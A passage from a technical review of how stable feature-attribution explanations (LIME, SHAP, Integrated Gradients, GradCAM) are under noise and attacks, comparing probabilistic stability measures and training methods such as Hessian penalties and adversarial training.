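That comparison leaves out much of the computation, because each new sample takes many random steps, each requiring a new explanation. With the 250 steps that Huang and colleagues use elsewhere, 15,000 samples require about three million explanations, so the saving is roughly a factor of four. The saving is much larger for rarer events. For unchanged explanations of wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, plain sampling would need about 7 × 10¹⁵ samples, whereas subset simulation needs about ten million explanations.

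The simulation stops when the estimated probability falls below e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Huang and colleagues report the natural logarithm of the probability, so a value of −100 means that the probability is at most e⁻¹⁰⁰ and may be zero.

### Which attribution methods change least

On 100 MNIST images, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were the least prone to changed explanations under both criteria. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input, and passes the differences back to the input features. Huang and colleagues suggest that using a reference helps both methods avoid sudden jumps in the gradient. The methods performed similarly on unchanged explanations of wrong predictions.

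They also compared explanation methods on several CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the results for one of them, ResNet20. GradCAM, the third method listed, uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to produce a coarse heatmap.

| Method | Lowest correlation found | Mean log probability of a changed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.017 | −20.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.038 | −45.1 |
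| GradCAM | 0.004 | −35.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.021 | −21.2 |

GradCAM ranked last by the worst-case criterion but second by frequency. The worst-case ranking means little here, since all four correlations are close to zero and a person would see four completely changed heatmaps. The log probabilities separate the methods much more clearly. Integrated Gradients ranked first under both criteria on all four CIFAR-10 architectures, but not on ImageNet, where its mean log probability over 20 photographs was −39.2, compared with −98.7 for GradCAM.

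Explanations can change often. For LIME and SHAP on MNIST, the mean log probabilities of a change lie between −0.31 and −0.46, which corresponds to changes in roughly 63% to 73% of random perturbations. Using 500 masked copies per explanation instead of 50 did not reduce this rate much.

Much of this instability comes from LIME's superpixels. The software divides each image into about 40 of these patches and draws new ones whenever the image changes, so a slight perturbation can alter the units that receive scores. When Huang and colleagues kept the original patches, the log probability for LIME fell from −0.37 to −34.2 on MNIST and from −3.78 to −100 on CIFAR-10. The lowest correlation on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 0.0001 to 0.0004. Fixing the patches therefore protects LIME against random noise on CIFAR-10, but a deliberate search can still find a perturbation that changes the explanation.

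Huang and colleagues conclude that the lack of robustness comes from the network's curvature, not from the attribution method. The patch experiment suggests the opposite for LIME, because changing only the method made explanations change far less often.

### Training and the two criteria

The criteria differ most clearly when the same kind of network is trained in different ways. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training and with training that penalizes a large input gradient or a large Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes). The table gives averages over 100 images, except for test accuracy.

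| Data set and training | Lowest correlation found | Mean log probability of a changed explanation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.02 | −18.63 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty | 0.01 | −21.77 | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Hessian penalty | 0.08 | −99.20 | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.25 | −100 | 70.3% |
| CelebA, ordinary | 0.08 | −21.58 | 91.7% |
| CelebA, gradient penalty | 0.06 | −70.22 | 91.2% |
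| CelebA, Hessian penalty | 0.09 | −100 | 90.4% |
| CelebA, adversarial | 0.55 | −100 | 78.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the Hessian penalty barely improves the worst case. The lowest correlation for each image averages 0.08, and because these correlations lie between 0 and 1, at most about a fifth of the images can have a lowest correlation of 0.4 or more. For the rest, the genetic search found a perturbation that changes the explanation, although random noise almost never produces one.

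On CelebA, the gradient penalty slightly worsens worst-case robustness but improves average-case robustness. The lowest correlation falls from 0.08 to 0.06, while the log probability that the explanation changes falls from −21.58 to −70.22. The probability can't distinguish CelebA networks trained with the Hessian penalty from those trained adversarially, because both have reached the floor. Their average worst-case correlations still differ, at 0.09 for the Hessian penalty and 0.55 for adversarial training.

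A bad region with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ can still be easy for an attacker to reach. For example, if the perturbation set is a max-norm ball around a CIFAR-10 image, a box inside it that is only 3.2% narrower in each of the 3,072 dimensions has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. A region can therefore span almost the whole width of the ball in every dimension, and random sampling will still almost never hit it.

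Averaging logarithms can also hide frequent changes. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's average of −18.63 corresponds to a probability of about 8 in a billion. But the average would be the same if explanations changed in half of all perturbations for 80 of the 100 images and the other 20 images had log probabilities near −90, and explanations would then change 40% of the time. A user who wants to know how often explanations change across a data set needs the ordinary average of the probabilities.

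For the Hessian-penalised network, the floor removes this ambiguity. None of the 100 log probabilities is below −100, and their average is −99.20, so together they exceed the floor by only 80. Even if a single image accounted for all of that excess, its log probability would be −20, which is a probability of about 2 in a billion. The network's explanations are therefore stable under uniform noise of this size on every image tested. Whether they are also stable under real noise depends on how closely that noise resembles uniform noise.

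Adversarial training gave the best results under both criteria on all three data sets. It greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, but by only 0.2 percentage points on MNIST. The MNIST results are harder to interpret because the paper gives the radius as 0.3 in one place and 0.1 in another.

### Astuteness and pairs of similar inputs

Huang and colleagues' probability describes artificial perturbations of one image at a time. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) instead compares pairs of inputs from the data. Its example is two patients with the same diagnosis, the same symptoms and similar backgrounds. A clinician would expect similar explanations for the model's predictions about both.

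Their measure, explainer astuteness, is the probability

P[‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r],

where x and x′ are independent draws from the data distribution. If λ = 2 and two patients are 0.1 apart, their explanations count as similar if they differ by at most 0.2. Whereas the local Lipschitz constant is a maximum, astuteness measures how often the ratio of the two distances stays below a chosen limit. As with other stability measures, a constant explanation gets a perfect score.

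Khan and colleagues relate astuteness to the smoothness of the model. They call a model f probabilistically Lipschitz if, for pairs of inputs within distance r,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

with probability at least 1 − α. This allows a model to change sharply in a few places. Estimating α takes only the model's outputs on pairs of inputs, whereas the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is difficult to compute.

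The link is easiest to see for methods that remove one feature at a time, such as occlusion. The score of feature i is f(x) minus the output without feature i. Suppose first that f always satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Moving from x to x′ then changes each of the two outputs by at most L‖x − x′‖, and so changes the score by at most 2L‖x − x′‖. With d features, the whole explanation changes by at most

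2L√d · ‖x − x′‖

in Euclidean length, so its astuteness is 1 for λ = 2L√d. With L = 0.5 and 100 features, λ is 10. Khan and colleagues obtain the same λ for SHAP. For RISE, which scores a feature by the model's average output over random masks that leave the feature visible, λ is half as large.

The argument is less secure when the model satisfies the condition only with high probability. For SHAP, Khan and colleagues lower the guaranteed astuteness from 1 − α to 1 − β, where β can be larger than α, because SHAP also queries the model on masked inputs. For RISE, they prove the result only when the condition always holds. They incorrectly claim a guarantee of 1 − α without further assumptions for methods that remove one feature at a time.

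The guarantee requires the model to be smooth on masked inputs as well as on real ones. For example, a model could output sin(1000x₂) when x₁ = 0, and 0 otherwise. If x₁ is never exactly 0 in the data, the model outputs 0 for every real input, so L = 0 and α = 0 on real inputs. If that were enough, the theorem would guarantee that the explanation never changes. But removing the first feature sets it to 0, so its score is −sin(1000x₂), which can go from −1 to 1 when x₂ changes by about 0.003. Slack and colleagues' biased classifier relied on the same difference between real inputs and the artificial ones that explanation methods create.

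Khan and colleagues found that smoother models had more stable explanations. They trained versions of a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit and no limit on the Lipschitz constant. With the strong limit, the astuteness of SHAP, RISE and CXPlain (which estimates the effect of removing each feature) reached 1 at smaller values of λ.

They also estimated L and α for four types of classifier on seven data sets and compared the predicted astuteness with the measured one. The measured value was higher on average in every case, as expected because the prediction is a lower bound, but the average gap over the range of λ varied from 0.003 to 0.761. A gap of 0.761 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes the prediction nearly useless. The radius r in this test was the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as close. Astuteness at that radius describes how explanations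 vary across much of the data set, and would hardly reflect the effect of perturbations too small to see.

Choosing an attribution method by its astuteness can give different answers for different models. For neural networks, LIME was more astute than SHAP on all four tabular data sets tested, but for logistic regression, SHAP was more astute on three of the four.

Khan and colleagues also point out that LIME can sort tabular features into bins before it explains a prediction. Two people aged 29 and 31 might then get completely different explanations because an age bin ends at 30, no matter how smooth the model is.

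### Adding features to an explanation

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, instead keep the explanation fixed and test whether it supports the prediction. They select the 25% of features with the highest attribution scores and mask the rest. They then reveal up to r more features and check whether the prediction stays the same as with the selected features alone. In one example, a classifier recognises a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but predicts a coral reef when three more patches are visible.

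A selection of features is *hard stable* at radius r if no choice of up to r additional features changes the prediction. Its *soft stability* is the share of such choices that leave the prediction unchanged, which Jin and colleagues call the stability rate. A rate of 1 means the selection is hard stable.

Unlike max-sensitivity and Huang and colleagues' probability, this test does not perturb the original image or compute a new explanation. A selection can therefore be hard stable even if a tiny change to the image would produce a completely different selection. The test also compares predictions with the prediction from the selected features, rather than the prediction for the whole image, so a selection that misses the turtle could be stable even though its label is wrong.

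Jin and colleagues divide an image into 196 patches, so an explanation selects 49 and leaves 147 masked. There are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three of the masked patches and about 10¹⁵ ways to reveal up to ten. Checking every choice soon becomes impossible, but sampling remains easy. The number of random choices needed to estimate the stability rate within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, is

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

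Here δ is the probability that the estimate is off by more than ε, not a perturbation. With ε = δ = 0.1, 150 samples are enough, whatever the number of features. If the prediction stays the same in 120 of them, the stability rate is between 70% and 90% with 90% confidence.

Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate for hard stability. If the prediction survives in all of N samples, where

N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε),

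then with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of the choices changes the prediction. For ε = δ = 0.1, 22 samples are enough.

The name "hard" is misleading because the certificate limits the share of violations without ruling them out. At radius 3, a share of 10% would still allow about 53,000 choices that change the prediction. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues used 150 samples for this certificate too, which lowers the limit to about 1.5%, or 8,000 choices. Ruling out even one violation at this radius with 90% confidence would take about 1.2 million random samples, more than twice the number of checks needed to test every choice once. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical, not adversarial, and may be insufficient when the stakes are high.

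### Certificates from smoothing

An earlier method, multiplicative smoothing (MuS), does prove hard stability. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed version that averages the predictions over many random masks, each of which keeps every feature with probability λ. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the definition of astuteness.) Revealing one more feature can then change the probability of any label by at most λ, because the feature is visible in only a share λ of the masks. The leading label's advantage over the runner-up can therefore shrink by at most 2λ per feature, and the certified radius is

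(probability of the leading label − probability of the runner-up) / 2λ.

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and λ = 0.25, the radius is 1.2, so adding any one feature cannot change the prediction. Even a completely confident classifier cannot have a radius above 1/(2λ), which is 2 for λ = 0.25. A smaller λ allows a larger radius but hides more of the input and reduces the classifier's accuracy.

Jin and colleagues compared their sampling method with MuS on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and more than 10,000 short texts. Their method gave useful guarantees for far more added features than MuS did. For the language model RoBERTa, MuS was competitive at small radii, but only with λ = 0.125.

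MuS and the sampling certificates guarantee different things, although the paper describes the sampling certificates as stronger. MuS covers every choice of features within its radius, while sampling only estimates how many choices are harmless. Sampling applies to the original classifier, so it does not reduce accuracy. A user who fears that somebody will pick the worst features would still need a proof like the one from MuS.

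On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by gradient-based methods, and all did better than a random selection. On text, the methods' stability rates were harder to distinguish. Selections that look similar can have quite different rates. For one photograph, the LIME and SHAP selections overlapped considerably, but SHAP's was more stable.

Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate without much loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues explain this by breaking the classifier's output into effects that require certain features to be visible together. An effect that requires two features remains after random masking with probability λ², so λ = 0.7 reduces it to 49% of its size. Effects that require more features shrink further.

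However, their bound on the stability rate is incomplete because it counts only effects among the added features. Suppose the output changes when features 1 and 2 are both visible. If the explanation selects feature 1, adding feature 2 can flip the prediction, but the bound ignores this effect. Including it makes the bound valid, and smoothing still shrinks every term by at least a factor of λ. The theorem also treats the distance to the decision boundary as fixed, although smoothing can reduce that too. The experiments are therefore better evidence for mild smoothing than the theorem is.

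### Attacks and ordinary corruption in medical images

The probabilities so far depend on uniform noise or on random choices of features. In a hospital, poor contrast or compression is more likely to degrade an image. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, using eight networks. They measured the average change in the explanation under an attack and under three kinds of corruption: reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise.

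The attack lowers the scores of the originally most important pixels without changing the predicted label or altering any pixel value by more than 2/255. Because the attack takes a lot of computation, it covered only 100 images per method, while the corruptions covered the whole test set.

They compared heatmaps in several ways, including the Euclidean distance and a measure of regional agreement. They computed the agreement by blurring both heatmaps slightly, rescaling each so that its values sum to 1, and comparing the two distributions. Identical maps score 1, and moving an important spot by one pixel lowers the agreement less than it would without the blur. The table gives results for SmoothGrad and GradCAM++, a later version of GradCAM, on skin photographs with the ResNet50 network.

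| Measure and method | Attack | Reduced contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Agreement, GradCAM++ | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Distance, SmoothGrad | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Distance, GradCAM++ | 50.1 | 9.3 | 25.9 | 25.3 |

Measured by regional agreement, SmoothGrad is more stable under attack, but GradCAM++ is more stable under all three corruptions. Measured by Euclidean distance, SmoothGrad is much more stable under everything except reduced contrast, where the two are nearly equal. The better method for a hospital therefore depends on whether it worries about attacks or about image corruption from scanners, and on whether it needs the exact scores or only the right region.

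SmoothGrad's figures hardly vary from column to column. Part of the change in its explanations may come from the random noise that SmoothGrad adds to the image, which would also make two explanations of the same clean image differ. Running the method twice on each clean image would show how much they differ.

Some of the change in the explanations under JPEG compression and speckle noise may be justified, because the predictions changed too. ResNet50's accuracy on the skin photographs fell from 91% to 77% with JPEG compression and to 73% with speckle noise, so the predicted label changed for at least 14% and 18% of the images, respectively. Reduced contrast lowered accuracy by only one point, which makes it the fairest comparison with the attack. Under reduced contrast, GradCAM++ explanations hardly changed, while SmoothGrad explanations changed about as much as they did under attack.

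A small-radius attack also does not show how much ordinary corruption can change an explanation. For a vision transformer on the same photographs, agreement for AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for transformers, was 0.87 under attack but 0.59 with JPEG compression. Compression can change pixel values by more than the attack's limit of 2/255, so the worst case within that limit does not cover it.

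## Training models whose explanations are stable

Researchers have also tried to make explanations more stable by changing how they train the classifier. Some search for the worst perturbation at every training step, as adversarial training does. Others avoid this search and penalise properties of the network, such as strong curvature, that allow large changes in the explanation.

### Robust attribution regularisation

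Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, applied the min-max objective to Integrated Gradients. They computed Integrated Gradients for the loss instead of the classifier's score, and used the original input x as the reference for the perturbed input x + δ. The resulting feature scores, IG(x, x + δ), add up to the change in the loss, a property of Integrated Gradients called completeness. If the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the scores add up to 0.3.

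The trainer then solves

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(x, y) + λ · max over δ in S of size(IG(x, x + δ)) ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and "size" turns the list of scores into one number. Suppose that λ = 1 and the size is the plain sum of the scores. By completeness, this sum is L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y). The two L(x, y) terms cancel, which leaves the largest value of L(x + δ, y), the loss that ordinary adversarial training minimises.

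Adversarial training is therefore a special case of this objective, but a weak one, because positive and negative scores can cancel. If a perturbation raises the loss by 3 through one feature and lowers it by 3 through another, the sum is zero. Chen and colleagues' IG-NORM method sums the absolute values instead, which gives 6. Their other method, IG-SUM-NORM, adds a multiple of this absolute sum to the adversarial loss.

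Chen and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and the usual losses, IG-NORM with λ = 1 has the same objective as adversarial training. The worst perturbation in a max-norm ball moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so no score is negative and the scores don't cancel.

The penalty uses Integrated Gradients from the old input to the new one, but a user's explanation normally starts from a fixed reference, so the penalty does not exactly match the change the user would see. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the scores with reference (0, 0) by (0.05, 0.05), while the penalty's path gives (0.1, 0). Both add up to 0.1 but divide it differently between the inputs, so testing is needed to show whether the training stabilises the explanations people use.

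Chen and colleagues ran that test on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, GTSRB (traffic signs) and Flower, using Ghorbani and colleagues' attack. Each table cell gives the accuracy on unperturbed images, then the top-k overlap between the explanations before and after the attack, both as percentages.

| Data set | Ordinary | Adversarial | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 / 46.6 | 98.4 / 62.6 | 98.7 / 71.4 | 98.3 / 72.5 |
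| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9 / 39.0 | 85.7 / 46.1 | 85.1 / 59.2 | 85.4 / 72.1 |
| GTSRB | 98.6 / 54.2 | 97.6 / 68.9 | 97.0 / 74.8 | 95.7 / 74.0 |
| Flower | 86.8 / 8.1 | 83.8 / 55.9 | 85.3 / 64.7 | 82.4 / 66.3 |

Adversarial training alone achieved 82% of IG-SUM-NORM's improvement on Flower, but only 22% on Fashion-MNIST. Chen and colleagues write that their models' explanations were consistently more stable than those of adversarially trained models. This is true of IG-SUM-NORM but not of IG-NORM, which did slightly worse than adversarial training on their other measure, the rank correlation between the two explanations, on Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and Flower (0.759 against 0.778). IG-NORM also protected predictions less well. On Flower, it labelled 24% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training and 47% for IG-SUM-NORM.

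Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with their one-pixel tolerance and still found that adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM made explanations more stable on all four data sets. Both methods had little room to improve stability on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST because most top pixels had already survived on the ordinary networks.

The objective is also hard to optimise. Computing Integrated Gradients means adding up gradients along a line, so both the search for δ and the weight update require second derivatives. When IG-NORM training stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was about 1, while the sum of absolute scores was still between 10 and 20. Training became very unstable as networks got deeper. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives are the cause, but think the architectures themselves may also be unsuitable.

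Later methods change the training objective. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) also presents its method as an extension of the adversarial objective, and *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains networks to keep the ranking of features stable.

### Limiting curvature

When an input moves a very short way, the gradient changes by the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) times that step. Adding up the steps along a path from x to x + δ gives

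change in the gradient ≤ H* × length of the path,

where H* is the largest size of the Hessian anywhere on the path.

In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) derive three changes to training from this bound. They add a penalty on the Hessian to the loss, replace ReLUs with softplus functions, and use weight decay, which penalises large weights.

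Weight decay helps because the Hessian's size depends on the weights of every layer. Dombrowski and colleagues measure the size of a matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a fully connected network has n layers, each with a weight matrix of norm w, and softplus functions of sharpness β, their bound becomes

H* ≤ (β/4)·(wⁿ⁺¹ + wⁿ⁺² + … + w²ⁿ).

For four layers with w = 2, the sum in brackets is 480. Reducing every norm by 10%, to 1.8, lowers the sum to 224. The bound is also proportional to β, so a smoother softplus, which has a smaller β, reduces the bound.

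Computing the full Hessian H takes one backward pass through the network for every input value, or 3,072 passes for a single CIFAR-10 image. For this reason, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* uses the exact penalty only on three tabular data sets. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate the squared Frobenius norm of H. They draw a vector v of independent standard normal numbers and compute Hv, which takes two backward passes. The squared length of Hv equals the squared Frobenius norm on average.

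On CIFAR-10, Dombrowski and colleagues' networks reached up to 88% test accuracy. All three techniques kept gradient explanations more similar after a perturbation, and combining them helped most. The perturbations were Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.5% and 2.5% of the brightness range. Dombrowski and colleagues call the noisy images "adversarially perturbed", but in this test they did not search for perturbations that would change the explanations. The result is therefore good evidence that the explanations are stable under random noise, but much weaker evidence that they are stable under attack.

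### Penalties for the average and the worst case

The Frobenius norm of the Hessian H measures how much the gradient changes on average. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ. If δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the mean squared change is σ² times the squared Frobenius norm. The worst-case change over a Euclidean ball of radius r is r times the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue, which measures the curvature in the most strongly curved direction.

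Two networks with 3,072 inputs incur the same penalty if the Hessian of the first has one eigenvalue of 10 and the rest zero, and the Hessian of the second has 3,072 eigenvalues of 0.18, because the Frobenius norms are the same. A random perturbation of length 0.1 typically changes either network's gradient by 0.018. The worst perturbation of that length changes the first gradient by 1 and the second by only 0.018. Huang and colleagues' Hessian-penalised CIFAR-10 network behaved like the first network, in that random noise almost never changed its explanations but a search usually found a perturbation that did.

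Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020), penalise the Hessian's largest eigenvalue instead. Their method, smooth surface regularisation (SSR), approximates the Hessian throughout the ball by its value at the centre. This approximation can fail. For example, the Hessian of f = x₁ + 0.001·sin(1000x₂) is zero at x₂ = 0, so the approximation wrongly predicts that the gradient will not change. Dombrowski and colleagues' bound avoids this problem by using the largest Hessian on the path, but their penalty, like SSR's, is applied only at the training inputs.

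ReLU networks raise another difficulty, because the Hessian of a raw score is zero inside every linear region. SSR therefore uses the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, which is curved because the network converts raw scores into probabilities. With two labels, its largest eigenvalue is

p(1 − p)·‖g₁ − g₂‖²,

where p is the probability of the first label and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two raw scores. If these gradients differ by a vector of length 2, the eigenvalue is 1 when p = 0.5 and 0.04 when p = 0.99. Training can lower the penalty by making the network more confident, which does nothing to the jumps in a raw score's gradient at the borders between regions. It can also bring the two gradients closer together, which limits the size of jumps in their difference but not how far its direction turns.

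Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The attack in the table tries to displace the 20 most important pixels. The researchers measured the cosine distance between explanations, which is 0 if two explanations point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. They summarised this distance over four attack strengths as the area under a curve. Lower values mean more stable explanations.

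| Training | Distance, gradient | Distance, Integrated Gradients | Hours per pass through the data | Accuracy on training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.60 | not given | not given |
| Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 82.9% |
| SSR | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 81.2% |
| IG-NORM | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 49.5% |

IG-NORM produced by far the most stable explanations, but the classifier it trained mislabelled half of its training images. The method was so sensitive to the initial weights that Wang and colleagues reported the best of several attempts. On Chen and colleagues' own data sets, IG-NORM had lowered clean accuracy by at most 5.7 percentage points, so the loss depends heavily on the task, and perhaps on the settings. Tripling the SSR penalty also lowered accuracy on the training images, from 81% to 62%, without consistently making explanations more stable.

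The table's comparison is unfair to adversarial training because Wang and colleagues trained that network on very small perturbations. These had a Euclidean length of 0.25 with brightness measured from 0 to 255, or about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, where tests of robust CIFAR-10 classifiers commonly use 0.5. They note that adversarial training made explanations much more stable when they measured brightness from 0 to 1. SSR's small lead is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with adversarial training at a normal radius.

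### Guarantees for methods that remove features

Methods such as SHAP and occlusion do not use gradients, so they need a different guarantee. Lin, Covert and Lee consider three ways to fill in a removed feature in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023). The baseline rule inserts a fixed value, the marginal rule averages over values drawn from the data, and the conditional rule averages over values plausible given the remaining features.

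Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Lin and colleagues prove that

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ g·h·‖x − x′‖,

where g depends on the removal rule and h on how the method combines the model's outputs into scores. With the baseline and marginal rules, g = L, and the theorem extends Khan and colleagues' bound for features set to zero, with the same h (2√d for SHAP and occlusion, √d for RISE).

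With the conditional rule, g = L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute value of the output and M is an upper bound on how fast the distribution of the hidden features changes as the visible ones change. The 2BM term is needed because a small change to a visible feature also changes which values are plausible for the hidden ones. For two normally distributed features with standard deviation 1 and B = 1, this term is 0.46 if their correlation is 0.5 and 5.6 if it is 0.99. Some researchers prefer the conditional rule because they find its explanations more informative, but its guarantee is weak when features are strongly correlated.

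A tighter bound than the theorem's holds for the Banzhaf value, an attribution method that resembles SHAP but averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features with equal weight. Lin and colleagues give it the same factor as SHAP, 2√d, but another of their results implies a factor of 2 for any number of features, compared with 20 when there are 100 features. There are 2ᵈ subsets of features, so if no subset's output changes by more than c, the list of all outputs changes by at most c·2^(d/2) in Euclidean length. Lin and colleagues show that the Banzhaf value multiplies this length by at most 2^(1 − d/2), so the explanation changes by at most 2c. The same calculation does not help SHAP, because its multiplier shrinks much more slowly as d grows.

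Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far too loose, since L must hold across the whole input space. Their experiments still supported the practical advice, as networks trained with more weight decay, which encourages a smaller L, had more stable Shapley values on wine-quality data and MNIST.

### Stable explanations from robust classifiers

A small L makes both a model's predictions and its removal-based explanations stable. But adversarial training does not guarantee a small L everywhere, because it controls the loss only near the training inputs, and masked inputs may be far from all of them.

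Even a small L is not enough to make gradient explanations stable. A classifier that predicts the sign of the rippled function is almost exactly as robust as one that uses x₁ alone, but its gradient changes direction quickly. Stable gradient explanations also need limited curvature, which robust predictions do not require.

Adversarial training does put some pressure on curvature. According to a second-order approximation in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, a perturbation of length r raises the loss by at most

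r·‖g‖ + (r²/2)·|ξ|,

where g is the gradient of the loss and ξ is the eigenvalue of its Hessian with the largest absolute value. At r = 0.1, the gradient has a weight of 0.1 and the curvature only 0.005. Adversarial training also minimises the increase in the loss, not this upper limit, so the curvature can stay high if the increase is small.

Shortening the gradients limits how much they can differ. If no gradient in the ball is longer than 0.01, no two can differ by more than 0.02. But dividing the rippled function by 100 shortens its gradient without changing how far it turns, so a user who sees the scores as a heatmap, rescaled to a fixed range of colours, would notice no improvement.

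The result for Integrated Gradients is more favourable. Kamath and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Chalasani and colleagues that adversarial training with the max norm leads to stable Integrated Gradients, with stability measured by the sum of the absolute changes in the scores. In experiments on small images, adversarial training also made explanations more stable on all of Chen and colleagues' data sets, and it did best in Huang and colleagues' comparison of training methods.

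On ImageNet the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues attacked the explanations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and found them much more stable than those of an ordinary one. The area for cosine distance fell from 0.93 to 0.31 for gradients multiplied by the image, and from 0.76 to 0.18 for Integrated Gradients. Kamath and colleagues added random perturbations to ImageNet photographs and found the opposite for two of three methods:

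| Method | Top-k overlap, ordinary | Top-k overlap, adversarial | With three-pixel tolerance, ordinary | With three-pixel tolerance, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 38% | 17% | 79% | 72% |
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 19% | 71% | 73% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% | 76% | 97% |

Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger data sets, although DeepLIFT is a clear exception. Random noise cannot explain the conflict with Wang and colleagues' results, because a competent attack should do at least as much damage as noise of the same size. The similarity measure does not explain it either, because Wang and colleagues also computed a top-k score, which rose from 1.05 to 2.55 out of a possible 3 for Integrated Gradients. The two teams may have used different networks or perturbation sizes. Running both tests on the same networks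 would settle whether adversarial training stabilises explanations at this scale.

Robust networks also tend to have heatmaps that look more sensible. Chen and colleagues found that their method produced explanations closer to what people consider important in an image, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which heatmaps resembled the image more as the prediction became more robust. A linear classifier without an offset shows why robustness and resemblance might be connected. The distance from x to its decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, which is also the length of x's component along the gradient w. Among images of equal length, those farthest from the boundary therefore most resemble the gradient. However, a recognisable heatmap is not necessarily stable, because a curved model can have a quite different heatmap at a point near x.

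### Explaining a model that already exists

All of these training methods make explanations stable by changing the model. They are useful to a developer who has not yet chosen a model and can weigh more stable explanations against lost accuracy. A regulator who wants to know why a lender's existing model rejected someone cannot use them, because a retrained model may decide for different reasons. In Tsipras and colleagues' constructed problem, for example, an ordinary classifier can rely on thousands of weak features, while a robust one uses the single strong feature. A correct explanation of the robust classifier would be stable, but it would not describe how the ordinary one decides.

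The regulator might instead train a smooth copy of the existing model and explain the copy. For removal-based methods, Lin and colleagues prove that the two models' explanations are close if their outputs are close enough. If the outputs never differ by more than c, the SHAP explanations differ by at most 2√d·c, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and c = 0.01, the limit is 0.2.

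The same theorem implies that the copy's explanations cannot be much more stable than the original's. The two models' explanations of each input differ by at most 0.2, so between two inputs the original's explanation can change by at most 0.4 more than the copy's. If the original's explanation changes by 1 and the copy's barely changes, the copy does not match the original closely enough for the guarantee to apply.

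Gradients have no such guarantee. The function x₁ is within 0.001 of the rippled function everywhere, and its gradient is always (1, 0). This constant gradient is a perfectly stable explanation of the rippled function's behaviour over distances much longer than a ripple, but it differs from the rippled function's own gradient at almost every point.

SmoothGrad needs no retraining, but it also explains a slightly different function. Wang and colleagues show that its scores are the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the average of the original model's outputs over Gaussian noise around x. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* similarly replaces ReLUs with softplus functions, but only when computing the explanation. The lender's decisions would still come from the original network, so an auditor who uses either method has to check separately that the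 smoothed model behaves like the original near the applicant.
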